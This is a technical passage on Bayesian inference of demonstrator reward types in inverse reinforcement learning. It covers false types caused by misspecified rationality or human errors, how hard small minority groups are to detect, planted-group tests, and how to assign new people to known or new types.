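When the reward has several features, a false type of this kind is a rescaled copy of another type. Every weight in E's reward would be about six times the corresponding weight in F's, and both rewards would have the same best policy. However, a person who really cared six times as much about everything would produce the same pattern, so behaviour in one environment can't show which explanation is right.

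A wrong η that is the same for everyone distorts the type count less, because all the rewards can rescale to compensate. The prior limits this rescaling.

### How much a wrong rationality parameter distorts rewards

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of a wrong η in gridworlds, with simulated experts who ranged from random to optimal, 30 random seeds, and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The damage depended on both the size of the error in η and the amount of data, and a slight underestimate appeared to be safer than an overestimate. A likely reason is that a high η makes mistakes nearly impossible under the model. If one of two actions is better by 1, a person with η = 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, but a model with η = 3 gives this a probability of only 5%, so the inferred reward may change to account for the mistakes.

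*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a small example in which annotators' reliability changes which response a method prefers. Two equally common types rate three responses. One type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. Direct preference optimization, fitted to everyone's comparisons at once, in effect ranks each response by how often a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. With reliability η = 1, the first response leads the second by 52.4% to 50.7%. With η = 0.5, the second leads the first by 52.2% to 51.3%. The rewards are the same in both cases, and the reversal would occur even with unlimited data.

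But merging everyone into one type also distorts the estimate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that a single logistic reward model gives the least weight to the people who choose most consistently. If the analyst gives E and F one reward, the estimate is 1.31, well below 1.75, the average of their values of η times reward. Aouad and colleagues then simulated language-model feedback with personas calibrated to real users. The standard estimate pointed 63 degrees away from the population's average preferences and disagreed with them on 12% of comparisons. Their own estimator, which counts only which option wins, reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8%. This harm from ignoring differences between people is a reason not to merge types too freely.

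### Errors that look like preferences

**Habit.** Some people repeat their last choice without reconsidering it. Suppose two travellers are indifferent between the routes, and each repeats the previous choice 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Each has a 63% chance of never switching in ten journeys. In about 20% of such pairs, one person always takes the fast route and the other the scenic one. This record favours separate types by 32,065 to 1. Each false type has a strong preference for the route that person happened to take first.

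The order of the choices can reveal a habit, because the Boltzmann likelihood treats repeated choices in the same state as independent. Someone who takes the fast route five times and then the scenic route five times has switched once, while a random ordering of the same choices would average five switches. Only 2 of the 252 possible orderings have a single switch. A real change of reward, like traveller D's holiday, produces the same pattern. This test can't detect a habit in a person who never switches, so the analyst would have to close the usual route for a few days and see whether the person returns to it.

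**Short planning horizons.** Suppose a person can collect a reward of 1 now or walk towards a goal worth 5 that is nine steps away. With γ = 0.9, the goal has a discounted value of 1.94 to someone who plans all the way. Someone who looks only five steps ahead doesn't see the goal, and takes the nearby reward 73% of the time with η = 1. A model that assumes full planning can explain this only by setting the goal's reward to zero, which produces a false type that seems to place no value on distant goals.

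If the same person starts four steps from the goal, their choices imply a reward of 5. The analyst can therefore fit the reward separately for short and long distances. A real lack of interest in the goal would lower the fitted reward at both distances, but a short planning horizon would lower it only at the long distance.

**Wrong beliefs.** Suppose the fast route is better than the scenic one by 2 when the road is clear and worse by 3 when there is a jam. There is a jam 10% of the time, so the fast route is better by 1.5 on average, and an informed traveller takes it 82% of the time. A traveller who believes there is a jam half the time expects the fast route to be worse by 0.5 and takes it 38% of the time. The false type has a lower reward for the fast route, though the two travellers would want the same thing if they knew the same facts.

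Beliefs often improve with experience. Suppose this traveller's initial belief is equivalent to having seen two jams in four journeys. After 36 more journeys on the fast road, with the usual rate of jams, the estimate falls to 14% and the chance of choosing the fast road rises to 79%. A model that clusters trajectories would put the early journeys in one type and the later ones in another, so the analyst should check whether types follow the order in which the journeys were recorded. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this by letting the demonstrator's estimate of the reward approach the true one over time, and notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning.

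A mixture model can mistake people who overlooked an option for people who dislike it. Suppose travellers have reward weights of 6 for a fast route, 3 for a cheap one and 1 for a scenic one. Those who know about all three take the cheap route 30% of the time, and would avoid it for 20 journeys in a row only about once in 1,250 times. Someone who has overlooked the cheap route never takes it, so the mixture adds a type that strongly dislikes it, even though that type still prefers fast to scenic by 6 to 1, like everybody else. When two types differ only on an option that one of them never chooses, the second type may therefore be false, and the analyst can check by showing those people the option.

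*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar idea for features that demonstrators neglect. It first collects ordinary demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to the features they underspecified and collects more. The model gives the two sets different rationality parameters but the same reward.

### When the count keeps growing

In these examples a wrong likelihood produces one extra type. With more people it can produce many, and a prior on the number of types doesn't prevent this. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that the posterior probability of every finite number of types tends to 0 as N grows, under these conditions:

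- No finite mixture of the assumed types reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly.
- Mixtures with enough types come as close to it as one likes, and the prior gives such mixtures some probability.
- A small change in a type's parameters makes only a small change in its distribution.
- Each finite mixture corresponds to only one set of types and proportions.
- As a type's parameters go to extremes, its distribution becomes either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily concentrated.

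The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the posterior settles near the true distribution, while no mixture of k types or fewer can come arbitrarily close to it. The posterior probability of any fixed number of types therefore goes to zero. This is worse than the inconsistency of the Dirichlet process under a correct model, where the theorem shows only that the posterior doesn't settle on the true number. Cai and colleagues expect Dirichlet process mixtures to diverge in the same way but don't prove it.

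In simulations with 50 to 10,000 points, the number of types the model inferred kept rising as the sample grew when the data came from two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than the normal distributions the model assumed. It also rose when only 1% of the points came from a Laplace distribution and the rest fitted the model. With a prior that allowed at most six types, the posterior moved to six. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells and more types with each larger sample.

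Whether this happens to reward types depends on the actions. Cai and colleagues prove that the normal distribution meets their conditions on the type family, so a steering model with normal errors around a best angle meets them too. If the real steering errors have heavier tails, that model should keep adding types.

The theorem does not cover records of a fixed number of discrete choices. If there are M possible records, any distribution produced by a mixture of types, even an infinite one, can also be produced by a mixture of at most M types. Either a finite mixture reproduces the population exactly, or no mixture comes arbitrarily close to it, apart from borderline cases that need infinite rewards. Either case violates one of the theorem's conditions. The condition that each mixture has only one set of types also fails, because short records can't identify many types.

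The inferred number of types can still be far too high. Suppose everyone has the same reward difference of 1, but η varies smoothly across the population. With ten journeys per person, a mixture needs at least six types to reproduce the distribution of records, so with enough people the posterior rules out any smaller number. With 40 journeys per person, the minimum is 21. A handful of types would fit almost as well, so the rest would appear only in very large samples. Adding people doesn't raise the number indefinitely, but longer records raise its limit.

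An inflated count of types can still be interpretable, because the extra types in Chaumeny and colleagues' simulations were mostly pieces of one real group.

### Letting reliability vary

The direct remedy for E and F is to give each demonstrator their own η. This also requires fixing the scale of each type's reward, for example by normalizing its weight vector to length 1. Giving each type its own η instead adds nothing if the reward's scale is free. Even with a fixed scale, it would still allow two types with the same reward but different reliability.

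For the travellers, fixing the scale leaves two possible rewards, 1 and −1. Suppose these are equally likely and η is distributed as the absolute value of a standard logistic variable, which keeps the prior on the probability of choosing the fast route uniform. The choices of E and F then favour a shared type by a factor of 1.9, where the maximum is 2, instead of favouring separate types by a factor of 156. The evidence that A and C differ falls from 321:1 to 43:1, which is still strong. But the model can no longer represent differences in how strongly people prefer the fast route, because any such difference is attributed to η. If A cares more about speed than B does, the model will represent A as more reliable.

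η should also stay positive. Some methods for preference data allow negative values, so that they can handle annotators who deliberately give the wrong answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) stresses that reversing the sign of everyone's η and of the reward leaves the likelihood the same but leads to the opposite policy. In a mixture, a negative η would also let C share A's type, as someone who wants to arrive quickly and reliably picks the slow road.

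A free η for each person is hard to estimate from short records. For preference data, *PEBS* (2026) shrinks each rater's calibration towards that of the group. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models reliability as a function of the context, alternates between updating that function and updating the reward, and proves that this procedure converges. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets η differ between comparisons so that the reward doesn't absorb the effects of bias. All three methods could reduce false types, but each was designed for a different problem and would need to be tested in a mixture.

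### Richer models of error

An analyst who suspects a particular error can include it in the likelihood. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses one Boltzmann distribution for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out, so clumsy execution needn't count against the plan. To model habits, the analyst can add the previous action to the state and give each person a tendency to repeat it. To model short horizons, the analyst can set how many steps each person looks ahead. Value iteration started from zero computes the values for one step, two steps and so on as it runs, so this takes more storage but little extra planning. Wrong beliefs take more computation to model, because each different belief about the environment creates a new decision problem.

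A flexible error model can also hide real types. Someone who dislikes the cheap route looks the same as someone who hasn't noticed it, so a model that allows for unnoticed options may wrongly attribute the dislike to not noticing. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) goes further and assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal behaviour, differing only in an unknown level of expertise between 0 and 1. That is reasonable when everyone is attempting the same task, but in the traveller example it would treat C as a very poor driver with A's goals.

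### Giving the data less weight

An analyst who doesn't know which error people make can treat the model as an approximation. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, condition on the observed data being close to a sample from the model, instead of being exactly such a sample. In practice this nearly amounts to raising the likelihood to the power

1/(1 + n/m)

where n is the number of observations and m is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The data then count as fewer than m observations, however many there are. To tolerate an error of about 0.02 in the probability of heads for a fair coin, m should be 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. In their example, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects a fair coin when the data come up heads 51% of the time, while the coarsened posterior continues to accept it. If heads come up 56% of the time, both reject it. For data from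 two skewed groups, a mixture of normal types kept adding types as n grew, but the coarsened version settled on two.

In an ordinary mixture, the power applies to each person's likelihood after summing over types. Miller and Dunson warn that the usual variables assigning people to types then no longer give simple updates. For reward types, an analyst could instead apply the power to the likelihood of each person's record before summing over types, since the error lies in the model of how each person chooses. The updates then keep their usual form, although Miller and Dunson's theory doesn't cover this adaptation.

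With m = 13.3, the 40 journeys from each of E and F count as ten, and the factor for separate types falls from 156 to 1.7. This value of m corresponds to tolerating an error of about 19 percentage points in a choice near 50%. It also reduces the ten journeys from each of A and C to 5.7, and the evidence that they differ falls from 321 to 1 to 18 to 1. The posterior stays uncertain however much data the analyst collects, which is appropriate if the model is wrong but discards useful evidence if it is nearly right.

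Merging types after fitting is simpler. E and F have the same best policy, so they would merge if types were compared by the value each loses under the other's policy, but not if they were compared by action probabilities. Merging can't remove false types caused by wrong beliefs or unnoticed options, because those types have different best policies. The value comparison would also merge A and B. The merging algorithm that Alamichel and colleagues extend offers no guarantee here, since it requires a correct model.

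### Testing types in a new environment

A reward describes what a person wants, so it should predict their behaviour after the roads, prices or information change, while an error pattern may not. The analyst can fit the types in one environment, hold each person's reward fixed, plan again for a new environment, and compare the predictions with what people do there. The comparison should include the main rival explanation, a model with one shared reward and a separate η for each person.

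The analyst could add a known bonus to the scenic route for E and F. Suppose the bonus is worth 1 or 2 to both, on the same scale as the reward difference. If they share a reward difference of 1, both become indifferent at a bonus of 1. If they have separate reward differences of 3 and 0.5 with η = 1, they become indifferent at bonuses of 3 and 0.5. The table shows the chance of choosing the fast route.

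| Bonus for the scenic route | E, shared reward | E, separate reward | F, shared reward | F, separate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 73% | 38% | 18% |

Without a bonus, the two explanations give the same predictions. With a bonus of 1 and a shared reward, ten journeys each by E and F would typically favour the correct explanation by about 100 to 1. The bonus helps only because it gives both people's rewards a common unit. If E and F valued money differently, the scale of their rewards would be ambiguous again.

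A failure to carry over isn't always a sign of error, since D really wants different things in a working week and on holiday. Some errors also carry over. A person who plans only a few steps ahead in one city will probably do so in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an expert whose behaviour exactly fits a reward slightly different from the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert performs, and no number of demonstrations removes the remaining bias. The test is therefore most useful when the analyst changes what the suspected error depends on, such as what people know or how far away the goal is, and keeps everything people might care about the same.

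## Finding small groups of demonstrators

A mixture can miss a real type. If three people in a hundred want something different from the rest, the model may group them with the majority and assign them the majority's reward. A method that then imitates or serves those three people will use the wrong reward, and nothing in the output will show the error.

### The prior odds of a small group

Suppose m people may form a separate type, and the alternative is that they belong to a type with n other members. Under the Dirichlet process, the partition formula contains α²(m − 1)!(n − 1)! if the two groups are separate and α(m + n − 1)! if they are merged. All the other factors cancel, so the prior odds of a separate group are

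α Γ(m) Γ(n) / Γ(m + n)

where Γ(m) = (m − 1)!. With 100 people and α = 1, the odds are 1 to 99 for one person alone, 2.1 in a million for a particular group of three, and 2.8 in a billion for a particular group of five.

The logarithm of these odds is the evidence that the group's behaviour must supply. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. One person needs 4.6 nats to make a separate type as probable as the merger, a group of three needs 13.1 and a group of five needs 19.7. The requirement per member falls slowly, from 4.6 nats to 4.4 and then 3.9. Under the restaurant rule, the first member starts a new type instead of joining 99 people in the old one, which requires ln 99 nats. The second joins a type of one instead of a type of 98, which requires ln 98, and the third joins a type of two instead of a type of 97, which requires ln(97/2). The group's own size therefore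 lowers the requirement only from the third member on.

Most of this penalty reflects the number of possible groups. Under the prior, it is still quite likely that some small group is separate, as the earlier argument about splits showed. But the prior spreads that probability evenly over all groups of the same size, and a hundred people contain 161,700 groups of three.

Raising α helps little, since multiplying it by five reduces the total evidence a group needs by only 1.6 nats, whatever the group's size. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the evidence needed per member either. If 3% of the population belongs to the minority, each member needs about 4.4 nats in a sample of 100 and 4.5 in a sample of 1,000. If the larger sample still contains only three minority members, each needs 6.7.

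### How many choices each member must supply

Suppose the majority takes the fast route with probability 0.85, as in the earlier example of 100 identical travellers, and the minority takes it with some lower probability. The table shows about how many journeys each person must make before the correct grouping is as probable as a single type for everyone. The calculation uses the uniform prior on the probability of taking the fast route and sets the observed frequencies equal to the true probabilities.

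| Minority's chance of choosing fast | One person | Group of three | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 95 | 75 | 66 |

A minority with the opposite preference shows up after a handful of journeys, but one that merely likes the fast route less than the majority does may take dozens to detect. To reach odds of 100 to 1, each member of a group of three indifferent travellers would need about 20 journeys instead of 15.

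Ten journeys per traveller are too few to identify the indifferent travellers. As in the earlier sample, about one member of the majority will typically have chosen the fast route five times or fewer. Two of the three indifferent travellers will typically have done the same, so the analyst can't tell them apart from that member of the majority.

The table covers one exact grouping. When records are ambiguous, the evidence supports many slightly different groupings, which together can make a second type probable. With enough people, the model can infer that a minority exists and roughly how large it is, even though it can't identify the members.

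### Is the Pitman–Yor process better at finding minorities?

The Pitman–Yor process produces more small types than the Dirichlet process. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023), a review, notes that it tends to favor models with small clusters. This makes it seem the natural choice for finding minorities, but favoring small clusters is different from favoring a coherent small group beside one large type.

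With strength α and discount d, the prior odds of a separate group of m, when K types already exist, are

(α + Kd) × Γ(m − d) Γ(n − d) / [Γ(1 − d) Γ(m + n − d)]

With α = 1, discount d = 0.5 and one existing type, the Pitman–Yor process gives prior odds of 1 to 66 that one particular person in a hundred forms a separate type, compared with 1 to 99 under the Dirichlet process. For a particular group of three, the odds are 1.2 in a million, compared with 2.1 in a million under the Dirichlet process. The discount makes it easier to start a type but harder to join a small one. The second member joins with weight 0.5 instead of 1 and the third with weight 1.5 instead of 2, and these reductions outweigh the higher chance of starting the type.

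The table gives the evidence, in nats, that a group needs against one type when the two together have 100 members. The mixture of finite mixtures uses β = 1 and the same geometric prior as before, with mean 10.

| Prior | One person | Group of three | Group of five | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 19.7 | 32.7 |
| Pitman–Yor, one existing type | 4.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 33.9 |
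| Pitman–Yor, ten existing types | 2.8 | 12.2 | 19.2 | 32.5 |
| Mixture of finite mixtures, one existing type | 8.6 | 16.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 |

The Pitman–Yor process regains its advantage when several types exist, because each existing type raises the chance of a new one. It needs four existing types to regain the advantage for a group of three demonstrators, and nine for a group of ten. In a sparse finite mixture, by contrast, which has many possible types and a Dirichlet parameter near zero, the prior probability of a new type falls as the number of occupied types rises, as *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation* (2015) points out.

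Even this comparison is too favorable to the Pitman–Yor process, because the expected number of types among 100 people is 20.7 under that process and only 5.2 under the Dirichlet process with α = 1. A Dirichlet process with α = 7.65 also has an expected 20.7 types, and its odds for a group of three beside one large type are 13 times those of the Pitman–Yor process.

A power-law prior suits populations with many types of very different sizes, but it does not automatically detect small groups. When there is one small group and one large one, the length of the records matters more than the choice between the two processes. For a group of three, the processes differ by half a nat, which is less than the evidence from two extra journeys by indifferent travellers, counted over the whole group.

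### Samplers that never find the group

The posterior may favour a minority type that the sampler never reaches. Suppose a reward has six features, and three demonstrators' records each fit the minority's reward better than the majority's by 10 nats, or 30 nats in total. The model must also learn the new reward from the group's behaviour, and suppose the penalty for this is 9 nats with one record. For each feature, the penalty grows as half the logarithm of the amount of data, so it is 11.1 nats with two records and 12.3 with three.

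| Members moved to the new type | Posterior odds against a single type |
|---|---|
| One | 1 to 36 |
| Two | 0.8 to 1 |
| Three | 103 to 1 |

The posterior clearly favours the full group, but a sampler that moves one person at a time has to start with a step that has posterior odds of 36 to 1 against it. DPM-BIRL also has to draw a suitable reward from the base distribution, which makes the first step even rarer. Miller and Harrison warn that the problem seems to be worse for mixtures of finite mixtures, because their lower prior probability for tiny groups makes it harder for the chain to pass through them.

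Split-merge moves can skip the intermediate states, but to separate three people from the other 97 they have to start from a pair with one person from each side. About one random pair in 17 does. An analyst can also fit a reward to each person separately, group the people whose behaviour departs from the majority's in the same way, and start one chain from that partition. If that chain keeps the small group separate while the other chains stay at a single type, the group is worth investigating further.

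### Summaries and scores that hide it

A small type can also appear in the posterior samples but be missing from the reported partition. Suppose the posterior has only two groupings, one that separates three people from the other 97 and one that puts all 100 together. Minimizing either Binder's loss or the exact variation of information selects the grouping with the separate three if its probability is above 50%. Minimizing the common lower bound on variation of information selects it only above about 79%, or about 86% if the small group is a single person. An analyst who cares about minorities should therefore use the exact loss instead of the lower bound, and should list any small group that appears in a substantial share of the samples, even if the chosen partition omits it.

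The adjusted Rand index changes little when a method adds tiny surplus types, and equally little when it misses tiny real ones. If the true types have 220, 150, 125 and 5 members and a method merges the smallest type into the one with 150, the index is still 0.99.

### Simulations with small components

The design that Chaumeny and colleagues took from Miller and Harrison includes a component with 1% of the data. A sample of 500 has about five members of that component on average, and about one sample in eight has two or fewer. The best summaries still gave the right number of components, as described earlier.

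But this small component is easy to find because it is tightly concentrated and far from the other three. Given the paper's means and variances, each of its points supplies at least 14 nats of evidence against the nearest large component. An indifferent traveller would need about 43 journeys to differ as clearly from the majority. The experiment shows that the summaries can remove surplus types and still keep a real group of 1%, if that group is very distinct.

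*Bayesian Sparse Gaussian Mixture Model in High Dimensions* (2022) tests more directly whether a small group can be found. Each simulated data set had 200 observations with 400 measurements each, and only eight of the measurements differed between groups. There were three groups, the smallest with a 2% share. The model, which has a prior on the number of types, found three groups in 96 of 100 data sets. Four other methods, including two that chose the number of groups with a standard penalized criterion, reported two groups every time. When set to find three groups, three of these methods divided the data into groups of more similar size, and the fourth still returned two. Here too the small group was far from the nearest large one, at about 68 nats per member.

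The same work shows that the distance between groups can matter more than their size. Among 420 human brain cells of eight known types, the model identified types with only 16 cells but merged 25 dividing fetal cells with 110 resting ones. In another simulation, where the data had heavier tails than the model assumed, the model found the right number of groups in 76 of 100 data sets. When it found too many, it tended to put outliers in small groups, which an analyst could easily mistake for real minorities.

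All these data are points from bell-shaped groups, and there seem to be no comparable tests for reward types.

### When a small type is not an artefact

Miller and Harrison describe pruning tiny types as common among users of Dirichlet process mixtures. *Posterior Distribution for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (2019) calls small clusters that do not reflect the process behind the data a serious concern when there are few real types. However, a rule that deletes every type below 5% of demonstrators will also delete a real type that makes up 3%.

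The merge-truncate-merge algorithm has the same difficulty. Alamichel and colleagues found that its result depends on a constant, c, and that too large a value removes every type. They suggest plotting the number of types against c and looking for a range where the number doesn't change. This is sensible for large types, but the smallest group in their simulation had 20% of the data, so the simulation doesn't show whether the algorithm would keep a small minority in that range.

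Consistent membership is better evidence than size that a small reward type is real, because members of a real minority are grouped together from one posterior sample to the next, while members of a surplus type usually aren't. Consistency isn't enough for a type with one member, since a single odd record can be assigned its own type in every sample.

New behaviour from the suspected members is the most convincing check. The analyst has already named the group, so the new data don't have to overcome the prior penalty for picking three people out of a hundred. If three indifferent travellers each make ten more journeys, those journeys typically give about 9 nats of evidence for a separate type, a factor of several thousand. If the group was a coincidence, the new journeys will usually look like everyone else's.

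### A planted-group test

An analysis may find no minority because it cannot detect one. A planted-group test checks for this by adding a known minority to the data and seeing whether the method finds it.

1. Choose the smallest group that would matter, and the smallest difference in reward that would matter. For the travellers, this could be three people who are indifferent between the routes.
2. Pick that many demonstrators at random and replace their records with simulated ones from the minority reward. Keep the original starting states and record lengths.
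3. Run the whole analysis with the same prior, sampler, starting points, summary and trimming rule as for the real data.
4. Count a success if the report contains a type made up mostly of planted members and including most of them.
5. Repeat with different people, perhaps 50 times, and include some runs with replacement records simulated from the majority's reward. Small types in those runs are false alarms.

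An analyst can use the prior odds to predict roughly whether a small group will be found. For three indifferent travellers among 97 others who choose the fast route 85% of the time, the correct grouping is more probable than the merged one in about 18% of planted data sets with ten journeys per traveller, 50% with 15, 74% with 20 and 98% with 30. These figures allow for chance variation in the minority's choices but assume a perfect sampler, so a real analysis may do worse. *Spying on the prior of the number of data clusters* (2020) provides formulas for the prior on partitions, which an analyst can use to compute, before seeing any behaviour, how many small groups to expect.

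If the analysis misses a planted group, starting another chain from the planted grouping helps to identify the cause. If the chain soon leaves that grouping and doesn't return, the records are probably too short or the rewards too similar for this prior. If it stays, the data may support the grouping and the ordinary chains may have missed it. Comparing the log posteriors can confirm this. If the ordinary samples contain the group but the report doesn't, the summary or the trimming rule removed it.

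Simulated minorities follow the Boltzmann likelihood exactly, so the test overstates how well the model would find real ones. Where possible, the analyst can plant real behaviour by asking a few participants to pursue a known goal, much as the *Mario Bros.* players had known styles. The conclusion should then state what size and kind of group the test could detect, such as "we would probably have found five people in a hundred who prefer the scenic route". This is a stronger claim than "we found no minority", and only the planted groups can support it.

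## Assigning a new person to a known or a new type

After fitting a mixture, an analyst may want to assign a type to someone who wasn't in the original data. The Dirichlet process gives a probability that this person has each known reward and a probability that they have a new one.

### The predictive rule

The Gibbs sampler's assignment rule also applies to a new person, treated as one more demonstrator. For one posterior sample, a known type's weight is the number of demonstrators assigned to it times the probability of the new person's behaviour under its reward. A new type's weight is α times the integral of that probability over the base distribution of rewards. If the new person faces the same decision problem as the other demonstrators, computing the known types' weights requires no planning, because their Q-values are already stored.

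Suppose A and B share a type, C has a separate one, and α = 1. A newcomer takes the fast route twice. A and B chose it 17 times in 20, so under their type the first choice has probability 18/22 and the second 19/23, which multiply to 0.676. The two choices together have probability 0.038 under C's type and 1/3 under a new type. We weight these by the number of people in each known type (2 and 1) and by α for a new type, and rescale. The newcomer then has probability 0.784 of sharing A and B's type, 0.022 of sharing C's, and 0.193 of having a new type.

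The table repeats the calculation for other records. Its last column uses an approximation by Choi and Kim, described below.

| Newcomer's fast choices | A and B's type | C's type | New type | New type, with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No journeys yet | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.784 | 0.022 | 0.193 | 0.288 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.861 | 0.000 | 0.139 | 0.364 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.347 | 0.178 | 0.475 | 0.710 |

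A new person with the same record as A still has a 14% chance of belonging to a new type, because evidence that two people share a reward builds up slowly. A new person who splits ten journeys evenly fits neither known type well, but the probability that they belong to a new type is still slightly below 50%.

These figures assume one partition, but the analyst should average over posterior samples. Type numbers change between samples, so the program should record whether the newcomer shares a type with A, with C or with nobody. It should add up the weights over all samples and rescale only at the end, because the newcomer's behaviour also makes some partitions more probable. Averaging over all five partitions of the travellers lowers the new type's probability from 0.475 to 0.438 for the even split. In about 30% of samples B has a separate type, and that type fits five fast choices in ten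 better than the type that includes A.

### Choi and Kim's shortcut

The integral over the base distribution is as hard to compute for a newcomer as it is in the sampler. Choi and Kim avoid it by replacing the base distribution with a single reward, the most probable one given the newcomer's trajectory alone. Their estimate of the newcomer's reward is a weighted average of this reward and the sampled rewards of the known types.

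Scoring a new type by its best-fitting reward gives it too much weight, because that reward always explains the behaviour better than rewards drawn from the base distribution do on average. Five fast choices in ten have probability 1/1,024 under the best-fitting reward and 1/2,772 on average, so the new type's weight is 2.7 times too large and its probability rises from 0.475 to 0.710. If a reward had six features and the behaviour informed each one this strongly, the weight would be about 390 times too large.

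The shortcut distorts the estimated reward less, and that estimate is what Choi and Kim wanted. For the even split, the newcomer's average reward difference is 0.11 with the shortcut and 0.20 without it, and both values describe someone close to indifferent. An analyst who wants to know whether the person is new can use a Laplace approximation to the integral, which gives 0.470. The analyst can also draw a large set of rewards from the base distribution, plan for each one in advance, and average their likelihoods for each newcomer. With many features, though, few of the draws will fit any one person.

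Choi and Kim tested the method on their simulated highway, with 40-step trajectories from a driver chosen at random from the three already in the data. The value loss was 0.32 ± 0.04 with a uniform base distribution and 0.30 ± 0.04 with a normal one, compared with 0.41 for a separate fit to the new behaviour, so sharing information reduced the loss by about a quarter. Expectation-maximization, which can only average the known types' rewards, had a loss of 0.82 ± 0.53 with up to six types and 4.14 ± 0.88 with up to three. Every new driver had a reward already in the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method recognizes a new type.

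### Choosing informative tasks and questions

A task can help to place a newcomer only if the types predict different behaviour in it. The expected information from a task is

H(predicted answer) − Σ_j P(type j) × H(answer under type j)

where H is entropy in bits and the sum includes the new type. For the first journey of a newcomer, A and B's type predicts the fast route with probability 0.82, C's with 0.17 and a new type with 0.5. The journey provides 0.23 bits on average, out of 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the type. A journey on a road that every type would take provides none.

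*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this principle to a single expert. After trying each available environment, the method selects the one with the largest information gain for the next demonstration. It needs substantially fewer demonstrations than passive selection, but it must compute an optimal policy for every environment. A mixture would require a policy for every combination of type and candidate task, plus more for the new type.

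Questions can replace tasks as evidence of a new person's type. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models users as two clusters with opposite preferences on every feature, and each person deviates from their cluster on each feature with probability p. If the clusters are equally common and p = 0.1, one answer identifies the cluster with 90% confidence and predicts any other preference with 82% accuracy. Three answers that point to the same cluster make it almost certain, but the accuracy of predicting an unasked preference can't exceed 90%, however many other questions the person answers. A preference that matters a great deal is therefore worth asking about directly, even when the person's type is known.

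*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes two prompts that have a language model pick one clarifying question. One lists K candidate preference profiles with their probabilities, much like a posterior over types. The other lists separate preferences, any subset of which the user might hold. A simpler baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks one question per turn with discrete answers, such as a scale from 1 to 5, and omits any preference the user doesn't feel strongly about. To combine answers on a scale with observed choices, an analyst would need a separate likelihood for those answers.

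The answer to a targeted question also provides little information about anything else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* assigns high rationality to the features the demonstrator was asked to attend to and low rationality to the rest.

### The cost of each mistake

Assigning someone to the wrong known type gives them a policy built for other people. Declaring a new type unnecessarily means learning a reward from one short record, and perhaps testing another policy. The analyst should declare a new type when its probability exceeds

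cost of a needless new type / (cost of a needless new type + cost of a wrong assignment)

After two fast choices, opening a new type is justified only if wrongly assigning the person to a known type is at least 4.2 times as bad as creating a needless new type. After the even split, this threshold is 1.1. Choi and Kim's shortcut lowers it to 0.4, which can reverse the decision.

How much a wrong assignment matters depends on what the policy will do. Sending the newcomer by A and B's preferred route loses nothing if they are indifferent, but loses a lot if they share C's taste. If the only decision is the next route, the analyst needn't declare a type and can choose the route with the higher average reward. The analyst can also collect another journey, which is often the best option when the probabilities are close.

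### When to refit

Instead of rerunning the sampler for a single ordinary newcomer, the program can reweight the stored samples by how well each one predicts the newcomer's behaviour. If w_s is the weight of sample s, the effective number of samples is (Σ w_s)²/Σ w_s², and the analyst should refit when it drops well below the number of stored samples, say to half.

Reweighting can't add a type, so if two newcomers share an unfamiliar reward, the program compares each of them with the base distribution but not with each other. Several apparently new people are therefore another reason to refit. With 100 demonstrators and α = 1, the next 20 people should start 0.18 new types on average, and the prior probability of three or more is below 1 in 1,000. Three convincing cases would suggest that the original sample missed part of the population or that something about the task has changed.

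Work on reinforcement learning in changing environments instead updates the mixture each time a new environment or task arrives. *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (2020) and *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022) score each arrival against the existing clusters and one possible new cluster under a CRP prior. The second paper then updates the clusters by online expectation-maximization. An analyst could update reward types the same way, but early assignment errors could persist, so an occasional full refit would still be useful.

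### Blending known policies

Some methods describe a newcomer as a combination of what earlier people did, not as a member of one type. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, present FLAIR, which handles demonstrations one at a time:

1. Try up to 2,000 random weightings of the existing policies, averaging their actions, and find the blend that best reproduces the demonstration.
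2. Keep the blend if the KL divergence between the states in the demonstration and those the blend visits is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise learn a new reward and policy from the demonstration, and keep whichever of the two is closer to it.

A similar rule would describe the newcomer with five fast choices in ten as an equal blend of A's policy and C's. That predicts their choices correctly, but it doesn't distinguish an indifferent person from one who alternates between two goals.

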